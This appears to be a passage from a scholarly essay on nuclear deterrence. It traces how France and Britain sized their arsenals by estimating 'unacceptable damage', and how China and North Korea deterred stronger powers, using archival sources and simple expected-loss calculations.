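Macron denied that France was joining an arms race and said that it did not need to match anyone else's arsenal. He attributed the increase to stronger missile defences in rival countries, the rise of regional powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the possibility that adversaries would act together. These reasons fit the doctrine's original logic. If 50 warheads have to reach their targets and defences stop one in five, France must launch 63, and if defences stop half, it must launch 100. If two adversaries act together and France wants to be able to do that much damage to each of them, the number doubles. The required force therefore depends on the enemies' defences and on how many enemies there are. The number of enemy warheads matters only so far as they can destroy French weapons before launch. Without a published total, nobody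 outside the French government can check whether the increase stays within these limits. Fried sees a possible erosion of "strict sufficiency", the principle of keeping the smallest arsenal that will deter, and notes that the term was absent from the speech.

Fried, following Tertrais's reading, notes that the speech also left out "unacceptable damage" and "centres of power", the more recent description of what France would target. Macron said instead that adversaries "would not recover" from the damage, however vast they were. Taken literally, this is a different standard, because it does not vary with what the attacker wants. Unacceptable damage only has to outweigh the prize, so a modest prize calls for a modest threat. Macron's version is closer to de Gaulle's image of a mortal wound than to his image of a torn-off arm.

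This is too little evidence to infer a new targeting policy. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' brochure, issued after the speech, still describes "absolutely unacceptable" damage out of all proportion to what an aggressor could hope to gain. In the ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an interview about the speech, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, says that France sizes its arsenal to inflict "unacceptable damage" rather than by reference to other countries' forces. Yet the brochure also states that the president's latest speech is the only authority on French nuclear doctrine, and that speech does not use the phrase "unacceptable damage".

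## Britain: how officials calculated unacceptable damage

In Britain, scientists, intelligence officers and civil servants tried for more than twenty years to work out in writing how much damage was enough, whereas French presidents mostly decided this in speeches and private remarks. Many of the British files are now open, and *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) quotes from them at length. Ainslie coordinated the Scottish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, so his judgements about officials' motives need some caution, but much of his account consists of the officials' own words. Michael Quinlan, who took part in this work as the senior policy official at the Ministry of Defence in the late 1970s, later described it in a chapter of Sokolski's volume.

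Britain assigned its nuclear forces to NATO and expected to use them alongside the Americans, whose arsenal was so large that Quinlan calls the British contribution an optional extra. But officials sized the force for a case in which the United States held back and Britain had to deter the Soviet Union alone, which an aide to Henry Kissinger called the "extreme 'go it alone scenario'" in a document published by the National Security Archive. To do so, they had to estimate the same quantity as the French, the damage D that would outweigh whatever Moscow hoped to gain.

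### The breakdown of a society

In January 1956 Lord Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, set up a group from all three services to study all-out nuclear war. It later took the name Joint Inter-Service Group for the Study of All-Out War, or JIGSAW. Its members thought that counting the dead understated the effect of an attack, which would disrupt the lives of many more people than it killed. They looked instead for the point of "breakdown", at which a society stops functioning. After studying Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan in the Second World War, they concluded that Japan had broken down before the atomic bombs fell. They estimated that a country would break down if an attack affected half its people, or three-quarters of those living in cities, and that destroying 30 to 50 percent of a city's buildings would affect everyone in it.

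The group then estimated how many weapons this would take. One estimate was 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads to affect three-quarters of the Soviet urban population, or 100 to 200 to affect half of it. Another began with the eight warheads needed for the Leningrad region and scaled up to at least 150 to 200 for the whole country. The highest estimate was 17,670. These estimates varied too widely for a government to use them to decide what to buy. JIGSAW was also estimating what it would take to make a society collapse, but the threat of much less damage might deter a government from trying to conquer Britain.

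### From 40 cities to five

In 1959 the British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group, a committee, tried to reconcile JIGSAW's "quasi-scientific estimate" with a view common among officials, that no sensible Soviet government would accept the loss of Moscow, or perhaps Leningrad, to gain any territory. Britain needed hundreds of warheads to meet JIGSAW's standard but only a handful to meet the officials'. The committee chose 40 cities and asked JIGSAW to model the attack. It would take 44 one-megaton weapons, with four on Moscow, two on Leningrad and one on each of the other 38 cities, and would kill 38 million people. Ainslie takes these figures from the historian John Baylis. The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought 40 cities excessive and arbitrary and proposed ten. The Royal Air Force, which would have flown the bombers, thought ten too few, while the Treasury wanted a low number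 because it would cost less. Ministers settled on 15 cities.

Estimates of what the bombers could do had changed, although no one had learned anything new about what the Soviet leaders would tolerate. According to Quinlan, officials in the late 1950s forecast that the force could knock out between 30 and 40 cities, but by 1962 they had lowered this to 15 because the government had cut the number of aircraft and Soviet air defences were improving. The original plan for 240 front-line bombers had been "scarcely more than a gut feeling". Quinlan admits that although officials occasionally tried to start with the deterrent they needed, their "governing methodology" was to work out what the existing or planned force could do and then consider whether that was enough.

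In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the government's senior intelligence body, made a new estimate of how much damage the Soviet Union would find unacceptable. It ranked Soviet cities by giving them points for population, administration, economic importance, military command posts and telecommunications. It deliberately left out psychological and political factors, although whether a loss is acceptable depends on the people who would have to accept it. The committee concluded that destroying 20 major cities would be unacceptable. It added that the Soviets might think the certain loss of only the five largest would leave them too far behind the United States. The five included Moscow, so the lower figure became known as the "Moscow criterion".

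These two figures suited the Polaris submarines, for which Britain arranged to get American missiles at the end of that year. In 1965 officials expected 13 of a submarine's 16 missiles to reach their targets, enough for Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. A second submarine at sea would add 13 more. One submarine could therefore meet the five-city standard, and two could meet the 20-city standard. In 1964 the head of the navy cited the higher standard in asking for a fifth submarine, which would have allowed the navy to keep two at sea at all times. He did not get it, and the lower standard still justified having only four. The 104 bombers available in 1964 could supposedly also destroy 20 cities, according to *Labour policy and the nuclear inheritance*, part of the official history of the British force.

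### The places Moscow defended

In 1971 Hermann Bondi, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, tried working out how much damage Britain had to threaten for the Soviet Union's expected loss to exceed what it would gain by attacking. To protect Britain alone, he suggested, it might be enough to threaten Riga or Odessa. To protect West Germany without American help, Britain would need either a serious chance of destroying Moscow or a high probability of destroying, for example, Murmansk, Kharkov and Kiev. Two colleagues objected. One of them, Victor Macklen, asked whether Bondi would like to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have a 50 percent chance of destroying Riga. This objection concerned Britain's reputation in Paris and had little to do with what would deter the Soviet Union, but Bondi raised his figures.

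By then the Soviet Union was defending Moscow with interceptor missiles, and Britain's Polaris missiles might soon be unable to get through. In April 1972 the chiefs of staff made a new argument to ministers, that the area under these defences must contain what Soviet leaders valued most because they had spent so much on protecting it. A force that could penetrate the defences could destroy those things and so, almost by definition, do unacceptable damage. Attacks on undefended cities might also be enough, but nobody could prove it. Admiral Hill-Norton, the chief of the defence staff, called penetrability "the overriding factor".

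Moscow's defences were better evidence than a points system, because Soviet leaders had spent money on them. But they showed only that the leaders valued Moscow more than the places they left undefended, not that they could accept the loss of Kiev and Kharkov, or that either loss would be worth bearing for the sake of Western Europe. The argument also let the Soviet Union set Britain's requirements, since any improvement in Moscow's defences made the British force inadequate even though it could still do the same damage to the rest of the country.

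A 1973 assessment put the chance that 12 Polaris warheads would get through at 45 to 88 percent. Britain responded with Chevaline, a redesigned front end for the missile that carried decoys and two warheads instead of three. It proved far more expensive than planned and did not enter service until 1982. From 1976 until then, the navy could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only when two submarines were available. Much of the time there was only one, and the navy had alternative plans to attack five or ten other cities, which did not meet Britain's own standard. Quinlan accepted this only as a temporary arrangement. Ministers who questioned the standard in 1977 were told that Britain could not abandon it secretly, and that admitting it could no longer hit Moscow would weaken the credibility of the whole force. The standard had begun as an estimate of what the Soviets feared, but Britain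 now kept it partly to protect that credibility.

### The options of 1978

The doubters in 1977 were David Owen, the Foreign Secretary, and Denis Healey, the Chancellor, who worried about the cost of Chevaline. In October they met the Prime Minister, James Callaghan, and the Defence Secretary, Fred Mulley, and the four commissioned a study of whether the Moscow criterion was still valid. Officials turned it into a study, led by Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office, of what the successor to Polaris should be able to destroy. They later combined it with a comparison of weapons by Ron Mason, the Ministry of Defence's new chief scientist, to make the Duff-Mason report.

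Duff's group defined unacceptable damage in two ways. Damage was unacceptable if it outweighed the benefits of removing Britain from the international scene or taking its resources, which is the basic inequality in official prose. It was also unacceptable if it would undermine the Soviet Union's ability to compete with the United States and China for a considerable time. The group then offered these options:

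| Option | What Britain would destroy | Submarines needed at sea, with the first version of Trident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow | Two |
| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | One |
| 3a | Ten cities, not including Moscow | One |
| 3b | 30 targets outside Moscow, with one warhead each | One |

For options 2 and 3a, destroying a city meant causing its breakdown. In the early 1970s planners assumed this required severely damaging half the buildings and killing half the people, but by 1978 they had lowered both figures to 40 percent. They also wanted to be able to explode warheads at ground level, because people in shelters might survive the blast of an explosion in the air but not the heavy fallout from one on the ground.

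The group ranked option 1 as the surest deterrent and option 3 as the least sure, but thought any of the options would be adequate. In June 1978 the senior Treasury official, Sir Douglas Wass, pointed out that Chevaline was meant to get through to Moscow, yet Duff's group had just written that Britain could deter the Soviet Union without hitting Moscow. Officials persuaded Callaghan to keep the report from Owen and Healey for six months, and in the meantime he approved another year's money for Chevaline. When the four ministers discussed the report in December, they found all the options "unnecessarily exacting" and thought that fewer than ten cities, without Moscow, might be enough.

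In 1977, before anyone began studying the criteria, the navy decided that the American Trident missile was the best successor to Polaris. Margaret Thatcher's ministers chose it in December 1979. According to Mason, they did not specifically consider whether each criterion was adequate. Option 1 would have required about 27 Trident missiles and five submarines, but by mid-1980 the government was planning for four submarines. Richard Mottram, a private secretary in the ministry, complained in the margin of a draft that his colleagues seemed "mesmerised" by option 1, when Polaris could not hit the bunkers either. "Does Polaris deter?" he asked. Quinlan's admission about method concerned the early years, but Ainslie argues that it describes the later decades just as well, and the Trident decision supports his argument. If nobody can calculate the right amount of damage, it is sensible to choose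 a missile on cost, reliability and American support, but the resulting damage figure should not be treated as evidence of what would deter the Soviet Union.

When the government announced the purchase in 1980, it described the threat as one to "key aspects of Soviet state power". Quinlan explains that this wording was chosen for ethical reasons and pointed towards plans not aimed exclusively or primarily at destroying cities. *Distinction Without a Difference*, a recent study of the legality of the change, uses the Duff-Mason report and other records to construct representative lists of targets and simulate the effects of the weapons. It estimates that strikes on the Soviet leadership would have killed between 3 and 10 million civilians, compared with 13 million for strikes on the population, and would have left large areas uninhabitable for decades. The toll would have been this high probably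 mainly because most of the leadership's bunkers were in or near Moscow. Option 1 also needed about twice as many warheads as any other, and they would have exploded at ground level to reach the bunkers, which produces far more fallout. Even on the highest estimate, the change would have spared some 3 million people, but the study also found that officials considered civilian deaths on this scale necessary for deterrence.

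### One million dead or ten million

Owen had written his own paper for the December meeting. Like Bondi, he started with what the Soviet Union stood to gain. He doubted that Soviet leaders would risk "even a single major Soviet city" to gain Britain alone. He thought a threat to kill one million people anywhere in the Soviet Union would be "more than adequate".

Quinlan replied in a memorandum of 18 December 1978 that Britain needed options "an order of magnitude higher", or about ten million dead. He argued that the Soviet Union had a different "threshold of horror" because it had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. A million deaths would be less than half of 1 percent of its population, and Quinlan thought it far from clear that Soviet leaders would find this "an unthinkable price for contemplating a conquest of western Europe" (quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike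 Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*).

Owen was thinking of Britain as the prize and Quinlan of Western Europe, which was worth many times more, so they could both have been right. Owen's case looks weaker if the British force had to protect the continent. But if the United States had stood aside and Western Europe was falling, Britain would also have been less likely to retaliate for its neighbours than for itself. De Gaulle saw the same weakness in the American guarantee.

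Quinlan's argument from the war is less convincing than it first appears, because the Soviet Union lost 20 million people fighting for its existence after Germany invaded, not in pursuit of some gain. The losses a country endures when it has no alternative are poor evidence of the losses its leaders would accept for a conquest they could do without, and the memory of the war might equally make them more cautious. The war did show that the Soviet state could survive enormous casualties, which matters if its leaders cared about the state but little about the dead.

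He also argued, in effect, that a small D lowers c, the chance that Britain would carry out its threat. Retaliation would probably mean the destruction of Britain, and Soviet leaders might doubt that a country would choose "incineration rather than subjugation" merely to inflict a modest blow. The argument has some merit, since a government that builds a token force may appear to lack conviction. But once deterrence had failed, killing ten million people would have done no more to save Britain than killing one million, and a prime minister might have found the larger order harder to give.

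The choice of number affected which weapons looked suitable. Owen wanted submarines with cruise missiles, but officials rejected these partly because the missiles could not readily meet Duff's criteria, especially options 1 and 2. Cruise missiles would have looked much better under a standard of one million dead, so each man's figure favoured the weapon he preferred. Owen still defended his view in his seventies, and said that the level of damage Britain needed to threaten had fallen since the 1970s.

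Quinlan conceded in the same memorandum that "in this field nothing is provable". Skeffington and Stirrup (2026), in *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan*, quote a similar passage from his 2009 book, which says that claims about what nuclear deterrence has achieved concern alternative history and cannot be rigorously proved. They summarise his theory as requiring losses that are unacceptable in relation to the adversary's specific aim. Owen had begun from the same principle, but he and Quinlan disagreed about what the Soviet aim was and how much Soviet leaders cared about their own people.

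### Leaving the Soviet Union behind a rival

The five-city figure of 1962 depended on the argument that Britain could deter the Soviet Union by threatening enough damage to leave it behind the United States, even if that damage fell short of national collapse. The chiefs of staff explained in 1972 that Soviet leaders wanted to overtake the United States and dominate the world, so they would be unwilling to accept damage that severely reduced their economic and military strength in that struggle. JIGSAW had suggested something similar to the chiefs in 1960, and Admiral Tirpitz had used the same reasoning to justify Germany's battle fleet before 1914. The British government made the argument public in its 1980 memorandum on Trident, which Quinlan drafted. He wrote that one practical test of how much Britain needed was what would leave the Soviet leaders "critically handicapped" in a continuing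 confrontation with "a relatively unscathed United States".

French strategists made similar arguments. Gallois argued that when two main adversaries are roughly equal, each has to take account of a third nuclear power that could cripple it and so upset the balance between them. General Méry applied this to both superpowers in 1977. He said the damage France could do to either one would leave it so far behind the other that it probably could not accept the loss. Prime Minister Barre spoke that year of the "decisive imbalance" France could introduce into a "contest among equals".

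The argument adds a term to the inequality. Let G be the further loss that the attacker would suffer if a rival took advantage of its weakness, and q the chance that the rival would do so. The attacker holds back when

s × c × (D + q × G) > p × V

Suppose the Soviet Union is certain to win a prize it values at 10, but retaliation would destroy five cities it values at 100 in total. Retaliation must then be more than 10 percent likely to deter it. If losing the cities would also be certain to put it behind the United States, a further loss of 100, the threshold drops to 5 percent. If the Americans are only 20 percent likely to take advantage, the threshold is a little over 8 percent, so their rivalry adds rather little to the threat.

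G is large only if the state has a rival close enough in strength for the damage to matter. A state far ahead of all others could lose several cities and still lead, and one already far behind would have no position to lose. The argument fitted the Soviet Union unusually well because the United States was a near equal and, by the 1970s, a hostile China lay on its border. The damage must also be large enough to affect the competition. When Bondi suggested that Riga or Odessa might do, another official, I. J. Shaw, objected that losing a couple of western cities would make no real difference to the Soviet Union's standing against the United States. The reasoning that had reduced the number of cities from 20 to five therefore did not justify a further cut to one or two.

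It is harder to say whether the United States would have exploited the damage from a British attack. Britain needed its own force in case the Americans refused to risk their cities for Europe. For the argument to hold, Soviet leaders who had seen the Americans refuse would still have to fear that they would take advantage of a weakened Soviet Union. Both are possible, because a government may decline to fight a strong opponent and still press a weakened one. But after a British attack on five cities, the Soviet Union would have kept most of its missiles, and the Americans would have had nearly as much reason as before not to attack it. The argument was particularly awkward for French strategists, because by their own doctrine even a damaged Soviet Union could still have deterred the United States.

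The disadvantage would therefore have been mostly economic and political, with years of slower growth and a weaker hold on Eastern Europe. For Option 1, by contrast, the Defence Policy Staff, a planning group in the ministry, argued in 1979 that losing governmental control in the middle of a war would leave the Soviet Union unacceptably vulnerable to the United States or even China. If nobody in Moscow could give orders, the surviving missiles might not deter anyone. This is the strongest version of the argument, but Soviet leaders who expected to lose control would also have a reason to attack the Americans at once.

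Conquering Western Europe would also have strengthened the Soviet Union against the United States, by bringing it factories, ports and skilled workers and depriving Washington of its main allies. If that advantage doubled the value of the prize from 10 to 20, the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack in the example would rise from 5 percent back to 10. Britain alone offered much less, so the argument works best for a state defending only itself, whose conquest would do little to help the attacker against its main rival. The officials whom Ainslie quotes inferred from Soviet ambitions that fear of falling behind Washington would have held Moscow back, but they cite no Soviet source for this.

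## China and North Korea: small forces that might be destroyed first

By the early 1970s Britain and France each kept at least one missile submarine at sea, where it would probably survive a Soviet first strike. China and North Korea built their first nuclear weapons without that protection. An enemy could hope to destroy every weapon on the ground, so s, the chance that the means of retaliation survive, was small and hard to estimate. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and in 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's. Neither attacked, and in both cases armies and artillery may have done more to prevent it than nuclear weapons did.

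### The border crisis of 1969

China and the Soviet Union, allies in the 1950s, had fallen out over ideology and their border. On 2 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and ambushed Soviet border guards. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, concludes that Mao Zedong meant the attack as a deterrent. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, and Mao wanted to show that China would fight. Soviet leaders instead saw an aggressive neighbour that did not seem to fear them. On 15 March they struck back with at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and about 10,000 artillery rounds.

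China had exploded its first nuclear device in 1964. Five years later, by the CIA's estimate, it had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. Crews had to load the missiles with liquid fuel before firing them. With a range of roughly 1,250 kilometres, the missiles could reach Vladivostok and Khabarovsk but not Moscow. Mao told an Australian visitor in November 1968 that "our country, in a sense, is still a non-nuclear power". Gerson finds no sign that the weapons made Chinese leaders bolder or more cautious when they planned the ambush.

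Moscow wanted talks about the border and used threats to get them. In a Mandarin radio broadcast on 15 March, the Soviets boasted of their nuclear-armed rockets and claimed that China had none, although China had fired a DF-2 missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Six days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, thought the Soviets were putting on an empty show of strength.

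The threats became more specific over the summer. In June Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the region where China tested its bombs. Five days later, over lunch in Washington, the Soviet diplomat Boris Davydov asked a State Department official "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. (American officials had raised the same idea with Moscow in the early 1960s, without success.) On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about such an attack.

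In Gerson's view, this news alarmed Chinese leaders far more than the broadcasts had, because a bluffing government would have little reason to consult others. They immediately set up a group to plan the evacuation of cities, told citizens to dig air-raid shelters, and mobilised the border provinces. Mao had ignored or rebuffed earlier Soviet proposals, but on 10 September he agreed to a meeting. Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport the next day, and formal talks began on 20 October.

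Agreeing to talk made the Chinese leaders more frightened. Kosygin had not explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike, and they came to suspect that the negotiations were cover for one. In mid-October Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear missiles on alert without asking Mao first. It is the only time China has put them on alert. Lin's order included a type of missile that was not yet in service, so he apparently did not know exactly which missiles China had ready. Because the order was secret, it can have done little to deter the Soviets, but it made an accidental launch more likely.

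### What restrained Moscow

China relied mainly on its army. At the airport Zhou admitted to Kosygin that Soviet leaders must know how limited China's nuclear weapons were, but warned that if they destroyed its nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "would fight to the bitter end". Chinese statements promised a "people's war", a long struggle by soldiers and guerrillas from a population of 700 million. Unlike China's missiles, the means of fighting such a war could not be destroyed in a first strike. The Soviet Union was also vulnerable to it because Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway lay close to the border.

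Gerson reports that most Soviet military specialists did not expect China's nuclear weapons to survive a first strike, but worried a great deal about its army. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the Politburo was terrified of a mass Chinese invasion. By his account, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that this would mean world war, and that a smaller strike would leave China able to fight on. Shevchenko's memoir is the most direct evidence of a debate in Moscow, but it is one defector's account, published years later.

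American analysts gave more weight to the missiles. The State Department thought that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon and would have to expect China to rebuild. The CIA judged a conventional air raid on the nuclear sites to be the most attractive Soviet military option, but it saw the same risk of retaliation and a risk of a long war. These were guesses about Soviet reasoning, and the Soviet evidence that Gerson cites suggests that China's army did more than its missiles to deter Moscow.

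Soviet leaders may also have worried about the United States, as Davydov's question suggests. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds nothing in the archives to support the claim. The administration chose neutrality, although Kissinger wanted to lean towards China. Its warnings were milder than the alleged threat. According to a document at the National Security Archive, a State Department official told a Soviet diplomat that the fighting could escalate if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision.

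China's threats may also have prevented nothing. Gerson finds no evidence that the Soviet leadership seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and he reads the hints of one as pressure for talks. If he is right, the crisis is better evidence about compellence than about deterrence. Gerson calls it a rare success for nuclear compellence, because the Soviets frightened China into negotiating. But the Chinese may have received Kosygin partly to interest the Americans, since Romania's prime minister had given Zhou a message on 7 September that Nixon wanted better relations.

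If Soviet pressure on China in 1969 was a success, the Soviet Union gained little from it. The border talks dragged on for decades, China moved closer to the United States, and Lyle Goldstein, in *Return to Zhenbao Island*, describes Chinese hostility as a vast drain on Soviet resources in the 1970s and 1980s. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, dispute the idea that a state needs nuclear superiority to get its way with other nuclear powers. The 1969 crisis only partly contradicts them, since overwhelming superiority got Moscow a meeting and not much else.

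### Doubt about destroying every weapon

China's missiles in 1969 were not a second-strike force by any strict standard. In *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century*, a study of China, Britain and France, the political scientist Avery Goldstein (2000) argues that a weaker state can deter an attack without being sure it could retaliate, as long as its enemy cannot be sure of escaping retaliation. Strategists call the enemy's doubt first-strike uncertainty. An attacker that expects to destroy every weapon could still lose a city if faulty intelligence led it to miss one.

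The defender's odds are better than one might expect. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each weapon, and that one failure does not make another more likely.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one of 10 survives | Chance that at least one of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |

An attacker who is 95 percent sure of hitting each target has a 40 percent chance of missing at least one out of ten. The table applies only if the attacker knows where all the weapons are. If there is a one-in-five chance that it has overlooked one, the chance that at least one survives rises to 52 percent. In practice, failures tend to occur together, because a mistaken map or a faulty guidance system can cause many misses at once. This makes both a perfect strike and a complete failure more likely than the table suggests.

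However, a single surviving weapon does much less damage than a whole arsenal. In the earlier example, the attacker values each of its cities at 20 and the prize at 10. If the weaker state has ten weapons and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker can expect half a weapon to survive on average. Even if any surviving weapon were certain to be fired and to hit a city, the expected loss would be 10, no more than the prize. If the weaker state has 50 weapons, two and a half survive on average, and a chance of retaliation above 20 percent is enough to deter the attacker. By this calculation, doubt about destroying every weapon deters an attack only if one city is worth many times the prize or the arsenal is fairly large.

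Goldstein's argument is stronger if leaders fear losing a city more than this kind of averaging allows. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision bringing even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". A politician who thinks like Bundy will not attack to gain a province at a 40 percent risk of losing a city, and perhaps not at a 10 percent risk either.

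The 1969 crisis is nevertheless hard to reconcile with Goldstein's argument, because Soviet specialists apparently had little doubt. Chinese specialists had so little faith in their country's missiles that Zhou played them down. Gerson infers that new nuclear states go through a "learning period" in which an immature arsenal and inexperienced leaders deter less than an established force would. Such an arsenal can also invite a preventive attack. In September 1969, four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked for advice warned that some people in Moscow wanted one.

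### Why China enlarged its force

For about thirty years after its first nuclear test, China behaved as if Goldstein were right. It kept a small, exposed force, and Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, call the vulnerability its leaders accepted "striking". Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, writes that until recently China's standard was the ability to destroy five to ten of an opponent's major cities. British officials had arrived at similar numbers.

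From the mid-1990s China worked harder to make sure its nuclear force could survive a first strike. It built road-mobile missiles, which are harder to find than missiles in silos, and submarines that carry missiles. Talmadge (2021), in testimony to a commission of the US Congress, interpreted these changes as an attempt to make both China and the United States vulnerable no matter which struck first. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, had already warned that improving American capabilities could push China to enlarge its force or adopt a riskier policy, such as launching as soon as it detected an attack.

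China has since greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal. According to Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum*, it had about 350 warheads in 2022, when the Pentagon projected 1,000 by 2030. The research group CNAS (2022) projected 620 to 1,250 for 2030. The Pentagon later estimated that the stockpile had reached the low 600s in 2024, and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. China has also dug more than 300 new missile silos. Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, describes China and Russia as nuclear peers of the United States.

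This suggests that Chinese leaders no longer trust a small force, but they may want a larger one without wanting to destroy more. Suppose planners in Beijing want five to ten warheads to reach their targets. If they fear that a first strike would destroy 95 percent of the force and that missile defences would stop half of the rest, they need 200 to 400 warheads. If they fear losing 97.5 percent in the first strike, they need 400 to 800. Much of the growth would therefore be consistent with planners keeping the old standard but becoming more pessimistic about American sensors, accuracy and defences. A government might also want the same weapons for prestige, or to keep the United States out of a war in Asia, and we cannot tell from the number of warheads which of these reasons matters most.

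### North Korea in 1994: artillery near Seoul

North Korea could hurt a stronger enemy long before it tested a nuclear weapon. Central Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and the North keeps long-range guns and rocket launchers within range of the city, in tunnels and hardened positions. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator warned that if war came, Seoul would become "a sea of fire".

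In the spring of 1994, North Korean technicians were unloading reactor fuel at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. William Perry, the American defense secretary, had his staff prepare a plan to attack the site. Perry and Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary, later wrote that they were confident the attack would destroy the site without spreading radiation, but expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South.

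In May the military commanders told President Clinton that they estimated such a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, along with a great many North Koreans and civilians. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought that a full-scale war could kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans, and cause more than a trillion dollars in economic damage. The journalist Don Oberdorfer later published both sets of figures. Both sets are for a case in which a raid on one site leads to an all-out war, and both sides fight it with modern weapons in and around crowded cities.

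Estimates for the shelling alone are much lower. In a 2012 study for the Nautilus Institute, Roger Cavazos estimated about 3,000 casualties in the first few minutes if the gunners concentrated on military targets, and about 30,000 within a short time if they fired on Seoul. He allowed for shells that fail to explode, people reaching shelters, and American and South Korean fire that would steadily destroy the guns. He could also draw on the 2010 shelling of Yeonpyeong island, when North Korea fired about 170 shells, many of which landed in the sea or failed to explode, and killed four people.

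Some later estimates have been high. In 2017 the US Congressional Research Service reported that 30,000 to 300,000 people could die in the first days of a conventional war, assuming that the North could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2020 that an hour's bombardment could kill or wound about 130,000 people if aimed at central Seoul, and more than 200,000 if aimed at all the cities near the border. The estimates differ mainly in how many guns fire, for how long, and how many people are caught in the open.

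Even if the lower figures are right, Clinton had reason to be afraid, because shelling would probably have been only the beginning of a war. But the lower figures make it important whether North Korea would have started that war over one reactor. Shelling Seoul would very likely have ended the regime without restoring the plutonium. Perry still expected retaliation, and even a modest chance of it was a strong argument against the raid because a million lives were at stake.

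The victims would mostly have been South Koreans. A threat to an ally deters a stronger state only as far as that state cares about the ally, but the United States also had about 37,000 of its own soldiers in the South. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had talked Clinton out of attacking.

Despite the artillery, Washington campaigned for sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as an act of war, and prepared to send reinforcements. Perry and Ashton Carter wrote that they had been willing to risk war to stop the plutonium programme. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that the North would freeze the programme, and a formal agreement followed in October. The artillery probably made the officials postpone an attack while they tried other means. Nobody can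 say what they would have done if those had failed. In 2006 Perry and Ashton Carter publicly urged the US government to destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad, so they did not think the artillery protected everything in the country.

### North Korea since 2017: nuclear missiles

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. In July 2017 it launched its first missile with enough range to reach the United States. That September it tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb, and in November it launched a missile that could reach the whole American mainland. For the first time, North Korean retaliation might hit American cities as well as a US ally.

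Casualty estimates rose accordingly. In October 2017 Michael Zagurek, writing for the website 38 North, estimated that between 400,000 and 2 million people would die if North Korea fired 25 warheads at Seoul and Tokyo. The toll depended on the warheads' yields, which ranged from 15 to 250 kilotons, and on whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of them exploded over their targets. His calculation starts at launch, so it does not account for weapons that an American first strike might already have destroyed.

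Some American officials concluded that they had to act before the missiles became reliable. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, questioned whether ordinary deterrence would work on a regime as brutal as Kim Jong Un's. That doubt made waiting look dangerous and a preventive attack more attractive. This is the fifth condition working against the weaker side. Officials discussed a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack intended to frighten Kim without starting a war. In January 2018, Victor Cha, whom the White House had considered for ambassador to Seoul, pointed out a contradiction in this plan. If Kim was too reckless to be deterred from using his weapons, there was no reason to expect deterrence to stop him from retaliating.

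Other officials publicly explained why they opposed an attack. The defense secretary, James Mattis, said a war would be "catastrophic". In August 2017 Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until someone could show that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first half hour from conventional weapons. "They got us," he said. Bannon's figure was roughly the city's entire population and far above any serious estimate, but a fear can deter just as well when it is exaggerated. A senior officer of the Joint Staff told Congress that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear sites "with complete certainty". This fits Goldstein's idea of first-strike uncertainty, and it is better documented than anything from Moscow in 1969.

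These statements show what officials feared but not which fear was decisive. Artillery, nuclear missiles, South Korean opposition and the chance of Chinese intervention were all reasons not to attack. In 2018 Trump turned to summit meetings with Kim, which did not lead to disarmament.

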